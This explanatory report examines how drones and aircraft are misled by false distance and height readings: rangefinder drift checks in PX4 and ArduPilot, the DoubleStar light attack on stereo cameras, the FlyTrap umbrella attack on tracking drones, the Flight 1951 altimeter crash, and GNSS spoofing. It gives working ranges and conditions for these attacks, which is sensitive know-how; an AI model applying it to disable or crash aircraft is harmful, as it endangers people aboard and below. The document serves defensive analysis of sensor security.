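Over the long term, PX4's height estimate follows one reference source, by default satellite navigation. If the operator chooses the rangefinder instead, as in PX4's typical indoor configurations, PX4 gradually adjusts the barometer and satellite altitudes to match it. A slow drift in the rangefinder then shifts those altitudes too, so they no longer reveal the error. A sudden jump still shows up as a disagreement between the sensors, because the other altitudes have no time to adjust.

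### Comparing the range with vertical speed

PX4 can also catch some drifts by comparing the rate at which the measured distance changes with the vertical speed that the estimator computes. The developers present this check as a way to notice something blocking the beam, such as a payload, but it also applies to interference. In the drift example, the measured distance stays at 10 m while the drone sinks at 0.2 m/s. The accelerometers register the start of the descent, and the barometer and satellite receiver register the fall in altitude. If the two rates disagree by more than a set number of standard deviations, PX4 rejects the rangefinder for the rest of the flight unless they later agree for at least one second while the drone is climbing or descending at 0.5 m/s or more. Hovering is not enough, because a stuck reading also looks correct when the height is constant.

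Noise limits how small a drift the check can find. Two genuine readings taken a second apart, each with an error of 0.1 m, typically differ by about 0.14 m by chance, so a drift of 0.2 m/s barely stands out. Over ten seconds the drift adds up to 2 m, which is easy to detect if the comparison speed stays accurate for that long. Inertial sensors alone aren't enough, because an accelerometer error of 0.02 m/s² produces a speed error of 0.2 m/s in that time. Satellite navigation can help, because its errors don't build up in the same way. PX4's documentation gives 0.02 m/s as a typical altitude drift for a stationary receiver, a tenth of the drift in the example.

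PX4 runs the check only when the rangefinder is not the primary height source and the drone is not moving horizontally. The second condition is hard to avoid because when a drone flies at 10 m/s over a slope of one in twenty, its distance to the ground changes by 0.5 m/s without any fault. Survey and spraying drones therefore do most of their work without this protection. The check also can't detect a constant offset, since the offset's rate of change is zero.

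The laser experiments on car lidars give a rough idea of how well these checks would catch interference. On the VLP-16, false shapes jumped by 35 cm. Jumps of that size would pass the 1.1 m gate, but they are two and a half times as large as the chance differences between genuine readings, so a hovering drone should be able to detect them from the rate. If false readings scattered by 1.5 m, as on the Helios, a little under half would fall outside the gate. Both estimates assume a single-beam rangefinder would behave like those sensors, which nobody has tested.

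### What ordinary flights show

Users of both autopilots regularly report that natural errors in the range reading change a drone's height. In *Rangefinder behaviour. Remove "jumping" obstacle feature*, a discussion on ArduPilot's forum, a user asks how to stop a copter from rising whenever something appears beneath it. Switching off obstacle avoidance made no difference, and another participant identified surface tracking as the likely cause. Draganfly's *Commander 2/3xl Terrain Following* gives a similar warning about the Canadian manufacturer's own drones. Over sparse plants, the beam may hit either a branch or the ground beyond it, which can cause erratic behaviour, and the edge of a car causes a sudden jump.

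A student who wanted to fly a metre above vineyard rows reported in *Proximity terrain following* that the drone went up and down "in a crazy way". The student proposed averaging the readings with a low-pass filter, but a participant who knew the rangefinder's internal settings advised against it because short readings from the vines would still pull the average down. The better method is to store recent readings, sort them, and use either the longest readings, which probably come from the ground, or the middle one.

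The choice between the median and the longest reading matters more under interference than it does over vines. Over a vineyard, five readings might include three of 2.0 m from the soil and two of 0.8 m from the leaves. Their average is 1.5 m, while the median and the longest are both 2.0 m, the correct height. If the drone is over bare ground and one of five readings is falsely 6.0 m instead of 2.0 m, the average is 2.8 m and the median is still 2.0 m, but the longest-reading rule places the ground 4 m too low and the drone descends into it. A median fails only when more than half of the stored readings are false.

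The assumed sensor noise involves a similar compromise, and two PX4 users adjusted it in opposite directions. In *PX4 Sync / Q&A* (2025), the notes of a developers' call, one participant had cut the setting from 0.1 to 0.01 m on a drone without satellite navigation. The drone's altitude fluctuated while range fusion was active. The lower setting may have contributed, because it makes the filter follow each reading more closely, but there was also some wind. The other user had raised the setting because the filter kept rejecting readings. The rejections stopped, but the height estimate got worse.

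That second user was replying to another report, *EKF mg hgt timeout*, in which a large drone flying indoors at a steady height shot up to the ceiling and the pilot had to cut the motors. Just before the climb, the autopilot had warned that its height estimate had timed out and that it was resetting to the range sensor. The user suggested that the sudden change in height registered as a fast fall, so the software added thrust. This is a user's theory, and the sensor was a sonar, not a laser, but the warning matches the five-second reset in PX4's documentation. If the theory is right, the reset can disturb the drone through its speed estimate as well as its height estimate.

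### When the autopilot gives up on the rangefinder

When the rangefinder gets no return, PX4's terrain following switches to a nearly constant altitude above sea level. This is harmless over flat terrain, but a drone flying at 10 m/s, starting 10 m above a slope that rises 1 m in every 20 m, would hit the ground after 20 seconds.

According to ArduPilot's *Terrain Following (in Auto, Guided, etc)*, a copter flying an automatic mission returns to its launch point if it needs terrain data and gets none for two seconds. It flies back at an altitude measured from home, even if the operator has set it to follow terrain on the return. If that altitude is 15 m and the land in between rises 20 m above home, the route goes into the hill.

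A stored terrain map is too coarse to replace the rangefinder in low flight, such as spraying crops from 3 m. The standard data have a grid spacing of 100 m and a typical error of about 10 m, and one developer found an error of 35 m at the top of a ski hill. The ArduPilot project considers the map suitable for flight at 60 m or more. The map also can't reveal a false rangefinder reading that is only a few metres off.

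In *Rangefinders for Terrain Following in Auto Mode*, a user reports that solar panels triggered this failsafe during inspection flights. The rangefinder reading jumped to about 130 m, the value it gives when it loses the return signal, and the copter broke off the mission. The user wanted an option to continue at the last barometric altitude instead, which would be reasonable over a level solar farm but not over hills.

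Another operator in the same discussion reported ten crashes in a year that included a week of flying over 350 maize fields. The operator said the failsafe had sent drones up into power lines or back through trees and pylons, but wasn't sure whether the drones had been following the lidar or the stored map. The discussion establishes no cause. The complaint is still relevant to jamming, because an attacker who makes the lidar lose the ground for two seconds could trigger the same return flight.

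*Lidar usage troubles* describes a copter that crashed after an uncontrolled climb over a pond. To reproduce the problem, its owner covered the lidar's lens with transparent tape so that it would lose the ground at a lower height. The tape cut the lidar's range from 120 m to about 40 m. The owner then flew the copter up to 40 m and ordered it home. It began to climb instead, while the displayed altitude dropped to zero and then below. The barometer showed the climb correctly. The owner stopped the climb manually and landed in a mode that doesn't hold altitude.

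Someone who examined the log found that the failsafe had worked as designed and restarted the return without the rangefinder. The filter's height estimate was wrong, and the discussion doesn't settle why. An estimate that was far too low would explain why the copter kept climbing. The test shows that dropping a bad sensor is not enough if the error has already reached the height estimate or reaches it by another route.

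Another participant in the discussion suggested that the rangefinder might report 20 cm when it lost the ground, and that the software would accept this reading because its minimum valid distance was set to 5 cm. The owner replied that this sensor reported only zero or 130 m in that case. The danger remains for rangefinders that do report a short distance when they lose the ground, and following ArduPilot's advice can increase it. Some copters disarm on the ground when a mission starts, because the rangefinder reads below its minimum and is treated as unhealthy. The documentation suggests lowering the minimum, perhaps to 5 cm, which stops the disarming but also makes the software accept more short readings as real.

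These accounts come from people who had problems with their drones, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. Some concern software that the developers have since replaced, and none involves an attacker. They still confirm the basic mechanism in real flights, where wrong distance readings from vines, glass and water moved drones up, down and off their missions.

### False data inside the software

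Most research on deliberately false data has targeted the software rather than the sensor. *False Data Injection Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles used for Package Delivery* (2024) simulates a delivery drone with the PX4 autopilot, the flight simulator Gazebo, and ROS, a framework through which robot programs exchange data. The researchers fed false satellite positions to the drone's navigation and false lidar data to its obstacle avoidance. They found that an attacker could generate both by adding malicious programs to the system, and concluded that such drones need to detect attacks in real time.

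That study was run entirely in simulation, and a program generated the false lidar readings. It therefore tested how the software responds to bad data, but not whether a laser could produce that data. A program inside the system can supply any value at any moment, whereas a laser's effect is limited by aim, random timing and the sensor's own filters. The study also deals more with obstacles than with height.

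Two other studies tested the estimators and their alarms, but without lidar. In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) fed PX4's filter false sensor values that stayed close to its predictions. The drones left their planned routes while the filter's innovations, the differences between measured and predicted values, looked normal. This happened in simulation and on real quadrotors in a laboratory, with reported deviations of tens of metres across the missions. Against a stricter detector from earlier research, the deviation was at most 2.5 m, so better monitoring reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

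*Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) examines ArduPilot, whose general failsafe lands the drone when innovations exceed a threshold for more than one second. The paper reports that interfering with the motion sensors the filter uses for its predictions caused crashes or deviations of more than 30 m that existing detectors missed. In some cases the whole estimator stalled. An alarm that relies on the filter's innovations is of little use once the filter stops producing them, so a monitor should run separately from the estimator.

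Both attacks required access to data or electronics inside the drone, which a laser on the ground doesn't provide. Kim and colleagues' finding about innovations carries over best because it depends on the filter, not the sensor. An innovation test checks whether a reading agrees with the filter's prediction, but a gradual error shifts the prediction too. Narrowing the gate helps little against gradual errors and makes the filter reject more genuine readings over rough ground. A second height source offers better protection if it keeps its own reference instead of adjusting to match the rangefinder.

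## Drones misled in flight through their cameras

Two research teams gave commercial drones false distance readings through their cameras and recorded how the aircraft moved. Comparable flight evidence is missing for lidar. In the first study, bright lights made the drone detect an obstacle that was not there, and it stopped or drifted away. In the second, a patterned umbrella made a stationary person appear to move away, and the drones following that person flew closer.

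### How two cameras measure distance

Many drones detect obstacles with stereo cameras, a pair mounted side by side. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. The software finds the same feature in both images, measures the shift between them (the disparity) and calculates

$$z = \frac{f\,b}{\text{disparity}}$$

where z is the distance, f the focal length and b the spacing between the cameras. Suppose the cameras are 12 cm apart and the focal length equals 700 pixels. An object 10 m away then shifts by 8.4 pixels, and an object 1 m away by 84 pixels. If the software pairs two unrelated features that are 84 pixels apart, it registers an obstacle at 1 m.

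*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) caused such false matches with two bright lights. Each light can appear brighter in one camera's image than in the other's, so the software may pair one light in the left image with the other light in the right image. Strong light also reflects inside the lens and leaves a green spot on the opposite side of the image, and the software may pair two of those spots. Depending on the geometry, the false obstacle appears nearer or farther than the lights.

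The team first tried this on two cameras made for robots and drones, the ZED and Intel's RealSense D415. In daylight, the ZED measured false distances with the lights up to 11 m away. On the RealSense, lights 10 m away created a false obstacle at about 0.5 m. Three neural networks for stereo matching made the same kind of error on images from the attack, though one smoothed out the reflected spots.

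### Sudden stops and sideways drift

To see how a drone would respond to such errors, Zhou and colleagues connected ArduPilot to AirSim, a Microsoft simulator, and inserted a program that altered the distances sent between them. A false obstacle close ahead made the simulated drone back away. One that stayed at a constant distance to its front right pushed it steadily to the left. The researchers also describe making a real obstacle appear far away so that the drone keeps flying towards it, but they did not do this in a real flight.

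They then flew a Phantom 4 Pro V2, a DJI drone that uses stereo cameras to avoid obstacles. In its ordinary flight mode, the avoidance software overrides the pilot. With the lights 7 m away, the cameras registered an obstacle 0.5 to 1 m from the drone. The software issued a warning and stopped the drone's forward motion, even though the pilot kept pushing the stick.

In ActiveTrack, a mode that follows a moving subject, the Phantom steers around obstacles instead of braking. The same kind of false distance produced a sideways command, and the drone drifted off course. When the researchers moved the false obstacle from side to side, the drone shook.

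The Phantom reacts to obstacles closer than 6 m. At night, the lights could create a false obstacle within that distance from up to 13 m away, and by day from 7 or 8 m (the paper gives both figures). The paper's headline range of 15 m includes false distances of more than 10 m, which would not trigger avoidance. Davenport (2022), in *This simple trick makes drones hallucinate*, an article from the researchers' university, puts the range at "dozens of yards", much farther than any range in the paper.

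The drones also flew at only 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground, and Zhou and colleagues give no success rate for these flights. The attack worked in snow, rain and wind, but could fail against a fast or high drone, or when the surroundings were brighter than 4,000 lux. An overcast day is roughly that bright, so full sunshine would probably defeat the attack. A delivery drone cruising at 120 m is far out of range, but the attack might work on one descending to drop a parcel.

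### What could have contradicted the false obstacle

The barometer, satellite receiver and inertial sensors measure the drone's own state, so they could not show directly that the space ahead was empty, as a forward-looking lidar or radar could. Zhou and colleagues say lidar might defeat the attack, but they did not test it.

The researchers tested an infrared check, in which the RealSense projects an infrared pattern onto the scene and calculates a second distance from how surfaces deform it. The false obstacle remained in every test, indoors and outdoors. They suspect that the bright light washed out the pattern. If so, this was a common-cause failure, in which one disturbance corrupts several sensors that designers had counted as independent.

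Another check uses the drone's own movement. If a drone backs 2 m away from a tree, the measured distance to the tree should grow by 2 m. An obstacle that stays 1 m away throughout is either moving with the drone or false. The check doesn't work once the drone has stopped, so it would help more against drifting than against a sudden stop.

Zhou and colleagues consider sensor fusion the best defence, despite the infrared result, and also suggest checking for overexposed pixels. They are less hopeful about polarising film, which removed the sun's glare but not the attack's direct light or its reflections, and about lens hoods, which narrow the camera's view and block only reflections from lights outside that view. Davenport is more optimistic, reporting that hoods and software updates could stop the attack. Davenport also reports that the drone's manufacturer was "very interested" and was working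 with the team on a defence.

### An umbrella that seems to move away

A drone that follows a person often uses a single camera. A neural network draws a box around the person in each image, and the control software keeps that box centred and at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as farther away and flies the drone forward. In *FlyTrap*, a study presented at a security conference in February 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues shrank the box with a patterned umbrella. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the network draws the box around part of the pattern.

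The size of an object in the image is proportional to its real size divided by its distance. The drone therefore settles where the false target looks as large as the person did at the start:

$$d_{final} = d_0 \cdot \frac{s_{false}}{s_{person}}$$

Here d₀ is the original following distance, and the two s terms are the heights of the false target and the person. If a drone follows a person 1.7 m tall at 12 m and the network locks on to a printed figure 0.85 m tall, the drone flies in to 6 m and stops there. It comes closer than that only if the box keeps shrinking during the approach, so Xie and colleagues also designed patterns with finer and finer detail, which the camera resolves only as it gets nearer.

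The researchers knew the inner workings of the two tracking networks they tested. In every trial, these progressive patterns brought the team's own drone within 0.5 m, while fixed patterns never did. But an operator carried the drone by hand until the box regained its original size, so the trials tested the geometry and not flight. The 100 per cent success rate for reaching 9 m in the same trials means little because the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 m and several already met the target.

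The flight evidence comes from three commercial products, with ten flights each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Crash (within 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 80% |

The researchers chose 9 m as the reach of a net gun, and they caught a Mini 4 Pro with one. They chose 6 m as a working distance for the DoubleStar attack. Ten flights are too few to rank the Neo against the HoverAir, and both drones started so close that they had only about 1.5 m to travel. Ten flights are also too few to show that the Mini 4 Pro is safe from crashing. Even if it crashed on one flight in five on average, it would get through ten flights without a crash about 11 per cent of the time.

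Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. The team had designed its fixed pattern, which resembled a standing person, to fool a different network. In the longer version of the paper, Xie and colleagues report that none of the three products reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests, so covering the person was not enough to fool the drones.

The Mini 4 Pro's controller showed the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella, and the drone then flying forward at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s. Xie and colleagues suspect that this drone checks its tracking state in a way that the two lighter ones do not, which would explain why those two rushed at the shrunken target and collided. An obstacle sensor could also have stopped the Mini 4 Pro, and the flights do not show which explanation is correct.

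### Checking the distance to the person

A forward lidar or a stereo pair would measure the distance to the umbrella directly and contradict the estimate from the size of the box. The drone could also check that estimate against its height. If it flies 8 m above flat ground and follows a person at a straight-line distance of 12 m, it looks down at them at about 42 degrees. If the box halves in size, the software infers a distance of 24 m, but at that distance the angle would be only about 19 degrees. The height comes from the barometer, which a printed pattern cannot affect. This check would not help a drone that hovers near head height, as the smaller products may do at 2 m.

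Satellite and inertial sensors would record the drone's approach correctly, but they can't show whether the person is moving away at the same speed. They could reveal an impossible jump in the person's inferred position. A gradual change would look like someone walking away, just as a slow drift in a rangefinder's readings stays inside the filter's gate.

Xie and colleagues tried three existing defences, all of which look for inconsistencies. They tested them on recorded video or in simulation, with versions of the pattern designed to evade them:

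- PercepGuard judges from the shape and movement of the box whether it belongs to a pedestrian. Its alarm rate fell from 61 per cent with the basic pattern to 3 per cent with the adapted one.
- VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate object detector and an estimate of the person's pose. It raised an alarm for 52 per cent of the adapted attacks and for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas, so its alarm could not distinguish between them.
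- VisionGuard looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's motion. It missed the attack at every setting, though at some settings it raised an alarm during normal tracking.

None of these measures how far away the person is, which is the quantity in error. The researchers also considered training the network to resist such patterns, but found no established method of doing this for tracking. A denoising defence designed for trackers is too slow to run during flight, and the researchers leave a faster defence to future work.

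The team reported the flaw to both manufacturers, according to Magill's *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (2026). A DJI spokesperson confirmed to Military.com that the company had received the findings (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026). DJI declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products are not for military purposes. Searches found no public statement from HoverAir's maker and no announced fix from either company.

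### What carries over to lidar

All three kinds of attack produce an error of distance, but they enter by different routes and last for different reasons:

| | Lights on stereo cameras | Patterned umbrella | Laser on lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Mismatched features in two images | Wrong object size in one image | Wrong arrival time of a pulse |
| Longest range shown | 13 m at night for a false obstacle that triggers avoidance | 12 m in flight, at least 20 m on video | About 110 m, against a car |
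| Timing needed | None | None | Depends on the sensor's protection |
| Effect of the aircraft's reaction | Moving away weakens the light | Moving closer makes the pattern clearer | Not tested in flight |

The last row matters most for how long an attack's effect lasts. A drone that retreats from a false obstacle tends to leave the range of the lights, so the attacker has to follow it. The umbrella's effect can grow as the drone responds to it. A constant rangefinder error is an intermediate case, because it moves the drone once and then no further.

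The Phantom's flights also show that an attack on obstacle avoidance needs little precision. With the lights at some distances, the false readings ranged from 0.5 to 16 m, but any reading under 6 m triggered a reaction. This weakens the case for random pulse timing as a protection for lidar. Random timing scatters false readings, which a height filter can easily reject, but a rule that brakes for any near obstacle could react to whichever false points land close by. How often it did so would depend on how many points the software requires before braking.

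Once a false distance has passed the sensor's own checks, there is no reason to expect avoidance software to treat a lidar reading differently from a camera reading. The Phantom results therefore make it likely that a false lidar return accepted by similar software would also stop a drone against its pilot's command. They do not show how often a laser could produce such a return in flight. With the same umbrella, crashes ranged from none to eight in ten depending on the product, so a success rate measured on one drone is a poor guide to another, especially one with a different sensor.

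## An airliner crash after one false height reading, and the certification rules

On 25 February 2009 an airliner crashed near Amsterdam after a single instrument gave its height as minus 8 feet, killing nine of the 135 people on board. Unlike the small, unoccupied drones in the camera studies, an airliner has a spare for most critical instruments and at least two pilots, and it has to meet some of the strictest safety rules in engineering. The false reading came from a fault rather than an attack, and the instrument used radio waves rather than light, but the flight recorders captured each step from the false height to the loss of control.

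### Flight 1951

According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), Turkish Airlines flight 1951 from Istanbul had two radar altimeters, which Boeing calls radio altimeters. The left one began to give wrong readings shortly after take-off, at about 400 feet, and repeatedly read −8 feet during the approach. The right one worked. The first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter, but the autothrottle, which sets engine power, took its height from the left.

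Just before touchdown, the autothrottle has to cut the engines to idle. Its software starts to do so when four conditions hold:

- the radar height is below 27 feet (8 m);
- the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees;
- the autothrottle is controlling the aircraft's speed;
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor levelling off at one.

On flight 1951, the false reading satisfied the height condition while the aircraft was at 2,000 feet (610 m). The crew had already extended the flaps to 15, as they would on any approach. Commanding a descent satisfied the last condition, and the thrust levers moved to idle. Until then, the false height had set off some spurious landing-gear warnings and stopped the crew from engaging a second autopilot, but it had not affected the engines. An error of this kind can stay almost harmless until a routine change in the phase of flight.

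Idle thrust looked normal at first. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway and about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway, so the crew had to descend steeply and slow down, which takes little power. For about 75 of the 100 seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft did what they expected.

After that it needed power and got none, while the right-hand autopilot, with its correct height, kept to the glide path. The lift of a wing is

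$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2\,S\,C_L$$

where ρ is the density of the air, v the airspeed, S the wing area and C_L a coefficient that grows as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. Between 144 knots (74 m/s), the speed the crew had selected, and 107 knots, v² falls by 45 per cent, so C_L has to rise by a factor of 1.8 to hold the same lift. The autopilot achieved this by raising the nose. Beyond a certain angle the airflow breaks away from the wing and the lift collapses, which is a stall.

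| Time relative to the stall warning | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 s before | 2,000 ft | About 170 knots | Engines go to idle |
| 61 s before | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | Aircraft joins the glide path |
| 24 s before | 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed drops below the selected value |
| 9 s before | Not given | 126 knots | Frame of the speed display turns amber and flashes |
| 0 s | 460 ft | 107 knots | Control columns shake to warn of a stall |
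| 9 s after | About 350 ft | Stalled | Pilots select full thrust |
| 15 s after | Ground | | Flight recorder stops |

The pilots had several reasons to miss the falling speed. They were running through the landing checklist late, and the disagreement between the altimeters had lit an amber warning that made them arm the speed brakes three times. A third pilot, aboard to watch the other two on this training flight, was passing a message to the cabin crew. The only cue about the autothrottle was the word RETARD at the top of the flight displays, and the Dutch Safety Board cites research showing that pilots seldom look at such messages. The airline's rules called for the pilots to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing the aircraft.

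The third pilot remarked on the failed altimeter over a minute before the stall warning, and the captain confirmed it. But the pilots could not know that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter, since neither their manuals nor their training covered the connection.

When the warning came, someone, almost certainly the first officer, pushed the thrust levers a little over halfway forward. The captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, immediately pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning but left the levers at idle. Correcting the power by hand was not enough while the autothrottle was still acting on the false height.

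### Why the healthy altimeter did not help

The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter only if the left one had reported a fault, but the left one marked at least some of its negative heights as normal. Its computer also passed its self-test after the crash. This autothrottle used the right altimeter only as a backup, not to check the left one's readings. The Dutch Safety Board calls the arrangement a relic of the original 737, which gave priority to the captain's side.

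Software that compared the two altimeters already existed. From 2006, new 737s with a Rockwell Collins autothrottle entered the landing mode only if the altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. On flight 1951 they differed by about 2,000 feet. But some 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had another maker's autothrottle that could not run the update, and no aviation authority had made the update mandatory. In tests after the crash, an aircraft running the software could still enter the landing mode on a false height if both autopilots were engaged, and the comparison could not end the mode once it had begun.

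Comparison with the barometric altimeter could also have exposed the error. Schiphol lies 11 feet below sea level in flat country, so an aircraft at a pressure altitude of 2,000 feet cannot be 8 feet below the ground.

Investigators never found out why the altimeter read −8 feet. Its manufacturer suggested direct coupling, in which the signal travels from the transmitting antenna straight to the receiving antenna without reaching the ground, perhaps helped by corrosion, snow or ice. If so, the altimeter correctly timed a real signal that had taken the wrong path, and lidar can make the same error.

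In the ten months before the crash, this aircraft's data recorder logged 148 erroneous radar heights in 1,143 flights. The engines had gone to idle in the same way on 23 and 24 February, and both crews had disconnected the automatic systems and landed safely. Neither crew reported the fault, because they could not reproduce it on the ground. Turkish Airlines received 550 safety reports from its flight crews in 2008, and none concerned altimeters. Boeing had reviewed two such events in 2004 and concluded they posed no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in.

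### Terrain warnings from a false position

Satellite-navigation spoofing now gives airliner crews a different kind of false height information every day in some regions. The terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored map of the ground, and warns the crew to pull up if high ground lies ahead. The system depends on satellite positioning, according to a risk assessment by IATA, the airlines' trade association. If a spoofer moves the computed position from the sea to a mountain range, the software checks the wrong part of a correct map and raises an alarm over open water.

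EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes in a July 2026 bulletin false "pull up" alerts during cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with air traffic control. Because the aircraft's systems give terrain alerts priority over traffic warnings, a pilot who obeys a false alert may climb towards another aircraft while the collision warning is suppressed.

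Pilots who ignore terrain warnings face a different risk. A workgroup whose findings appear in a 2024 meeting paper of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, named degraded terrain warning systems as its greatest safety concern. After spoofing, the systems did not work correctly even once genuine satellite signals had returned. The workgroup called the number of false alerts "astounding" and saw an "increasing normalization of risk". If a pilot gets twenty false alarms for every real one, ignoring them all will be right twenty times out of twenty-one, but the other time the aircraft flies into a hill that the system had correctly detected.

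No European authority seems to publish a count of these false alarms, but there are figures for the interference behind them. EASA's web page on the problem (2026) listed 43 affected flight information regions, the blocks into which states divide airspace, over seven days and 49 over thirty. It marked ten of the 49 for spoofing. According to the page, impossible speeds between two reported positions can indicate spoofing, so a slow, plausible shift would probably escape that test. EASA does not require airlines to report jamming that had no effect on safety, but it wants reports of every spoofing event, including false terrain alerts. That distinction seems sensible, because missing reports had helped to hide the altimeter problem before the crash of flight 1951.

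In June 2025, ministers from 13 European states asked the European Commission for immediate action on GNSS interference. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), published in February, schedules common procedures for false terrain alerts for the same year. In its July bulletin, however, EASA did not consider the interference an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory orders, so its advice to manufacturers and airlines remains voluntary.

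An autonomous aircraft that checks its lidar against a terrain map has the same weakness. Suppose a drone hovers 30 m above a valley floor while spoofing moves its computed position to a hillside 25 m higher. Subtracting the map's ground elevation from the satellite altitude gives a height of 5 m, while the lidar correctly measures 30 m. Software that gives the map priority will discard the lidar reading and climb. An attacker who can spoof satellite signals can therefore make the aircraft ignore its lidar without using a laser.

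### The single-failure rule

An aviation authority must certify an airliner's design before the type can carry passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 under Part 25 of its regulations, which covers large aeroplanes. Since a 2024 amendment, the section on systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, has explicitly required that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. Before then, the FAA asked for protection against single failures through guidance on how to comply. The European counterpart, CS 25.1309, already contained both requirements.

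"Extremely improbable" means on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in a billion hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so the manufacturer calculates it. Engineers list the ways each component can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and combine the rates in a fault tree. If either of two failures is enough to cause the harm, their probabilities add. If both have to happen, and they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

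$$P(A \text{ or } B) \approx P(A) + P(B), \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$$

Boeing estimated that in 2008, over 7.98 million flight hours, 737s of this generation had 456 cases in which an altimeter gave a wrong height with no failure message. If the left and right altimeters shared these equally, each made such a silent error about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. The chance of both doing so in the same hour is then about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, just inside the target. But the autothrottle on flight 1951 used only the left altimeter, so one silent error there, expected about once in 35,000 hours, was enough to give it a false height.

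The design passed certification because a false height was not supposed to be catastrophic. The Dutch Safety Board explains that no aircraft could be certified under a strict ban on one failing system affecting another. In practice, the rules allow a failure to spread if the crew gets a timely and unambiguous warning and the flight manual or ordinary airmanship covers the response. The Board found that the low-speed warnings on flight 1951 met these criteria, although none identified the altimeter.

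This reasoning doesn't apply to an aircraft without a pilot. If nobody is aboard to notice the falling speed and push the thrust levers forward, the same false height leads directly to a crash, and the designer has to classify it as a failure that causes one. A remote operator might be able to take the pilot's place, but only with the right data and enough time. On flight 1951, the speed dropped below its selected value 24 seconds before the stall warning, and the three pilots in the cockpit didn't notice in that time.

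Calculated failure rates are also only as accurate as the reports behind them. Boeing's estimate for the fleet works out to one silent error in about 17,500 hours, but the data recorder on the accident aircraft showed one erroneous height every 23 hours, a rate about 750 times higher. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, because that aircraft may have been unusually bad and some of its errors occurred when no system was using the reading. Even so, calculating the chance of a double failure means multiplying the rates for the two sensors, which widens the difference to a factor of more than 500,000.

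The Dutch Safety Board also questioned calculating the rates per hour of the whole flight, because the autothrottle can wrongly enter its landing mode only during the approach. Boeing's yearly figures show seven such events up to the end of 2008 in about 44 million flight hours, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. (The Board's text gives 12, which matches the figures only if the five from early 2009 are included.) If the error can occur during only five minutes of a three-hour flight, the rate during those minutes is 36 times the whole-flight rate.

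### What an attacker does to the multiplication

The product formula holds only if one failure makes the other no more likely. The general form is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where P(B | A) is the probability of B once A has happened. For two unrelated faults it is simply P(B). For two identical lidars side by side under a drone, lit by the same laser, it may be close to 1.

Engineers sometimes allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of each sensor's failures hits both sensors at once. With a failure rate λ per sensor, the rate of double failures becomes roughly

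$$P \approx \beta\lambda + \big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2$$

If λ = 10⁻⁵ an hour and β = 0, the sensors fail independently and the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, ten times better than the target for airliners. If 1 per cent of failures are shared, the chance rises to 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Shared failures account for nearly all of this, so adding a third identical lidar would hardly change it.

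Certification rules already require designers to look for common causes of accidental failure, such as a shared power supply or a bursting tyre that cuts two cables. Accidents can happen at any point in a flight, but an attacker can wait for the final approach, so the low share of flight time spent there no longer lowers the risk. The formula also needs a failure rate, and nobody has statistics on lasers aimed at aircraft lidars. Even a past rate of zero would be a poor guide to the year after somebody publishes a cheap method.

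Satellite spoofing shows the effect in service. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation* (2026), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, warns that interference affects several aircraft systems at once, including some not previously recognised as dependent on satellite navigation. It lists possible effects including degraded terrain warnings, errors in traffic warnings, and corruption of the receiver for the runway's landing beam. A fault tree that treated these as separate instruments would have multiplied their failure rates, understating the chance that they fail together. EASA now asks manufacturers to assess what happens when interference reaches several systems simultaneously.

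A lidar and a radar altimeter make a better pair than two lidars, but a fault in any software, power supply or mounting they share can still affect both. A later section explains how to compare such pairs.

### Do the security standards cover light?

Deliberate interference falls under a separate set of standards. In 2014, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published equivalent standards, DO-326A and ED-202A, on how manufacturers assess and manage security risks to an aircraft's systems. The European code for large aeroplanes added a requirement to protect against these risks in 2020. The FAA had been imposing this requirement aircraft by aircraft, and in August 2024 it proposed adding it to Part 25.

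These rules all depend on the term "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". The 2014 definition covers human action through unauthorised access to, or disruption of, an aircraft's information and system interfaces. It includes malicious software and forged data, leaves out physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, and does not mention light.

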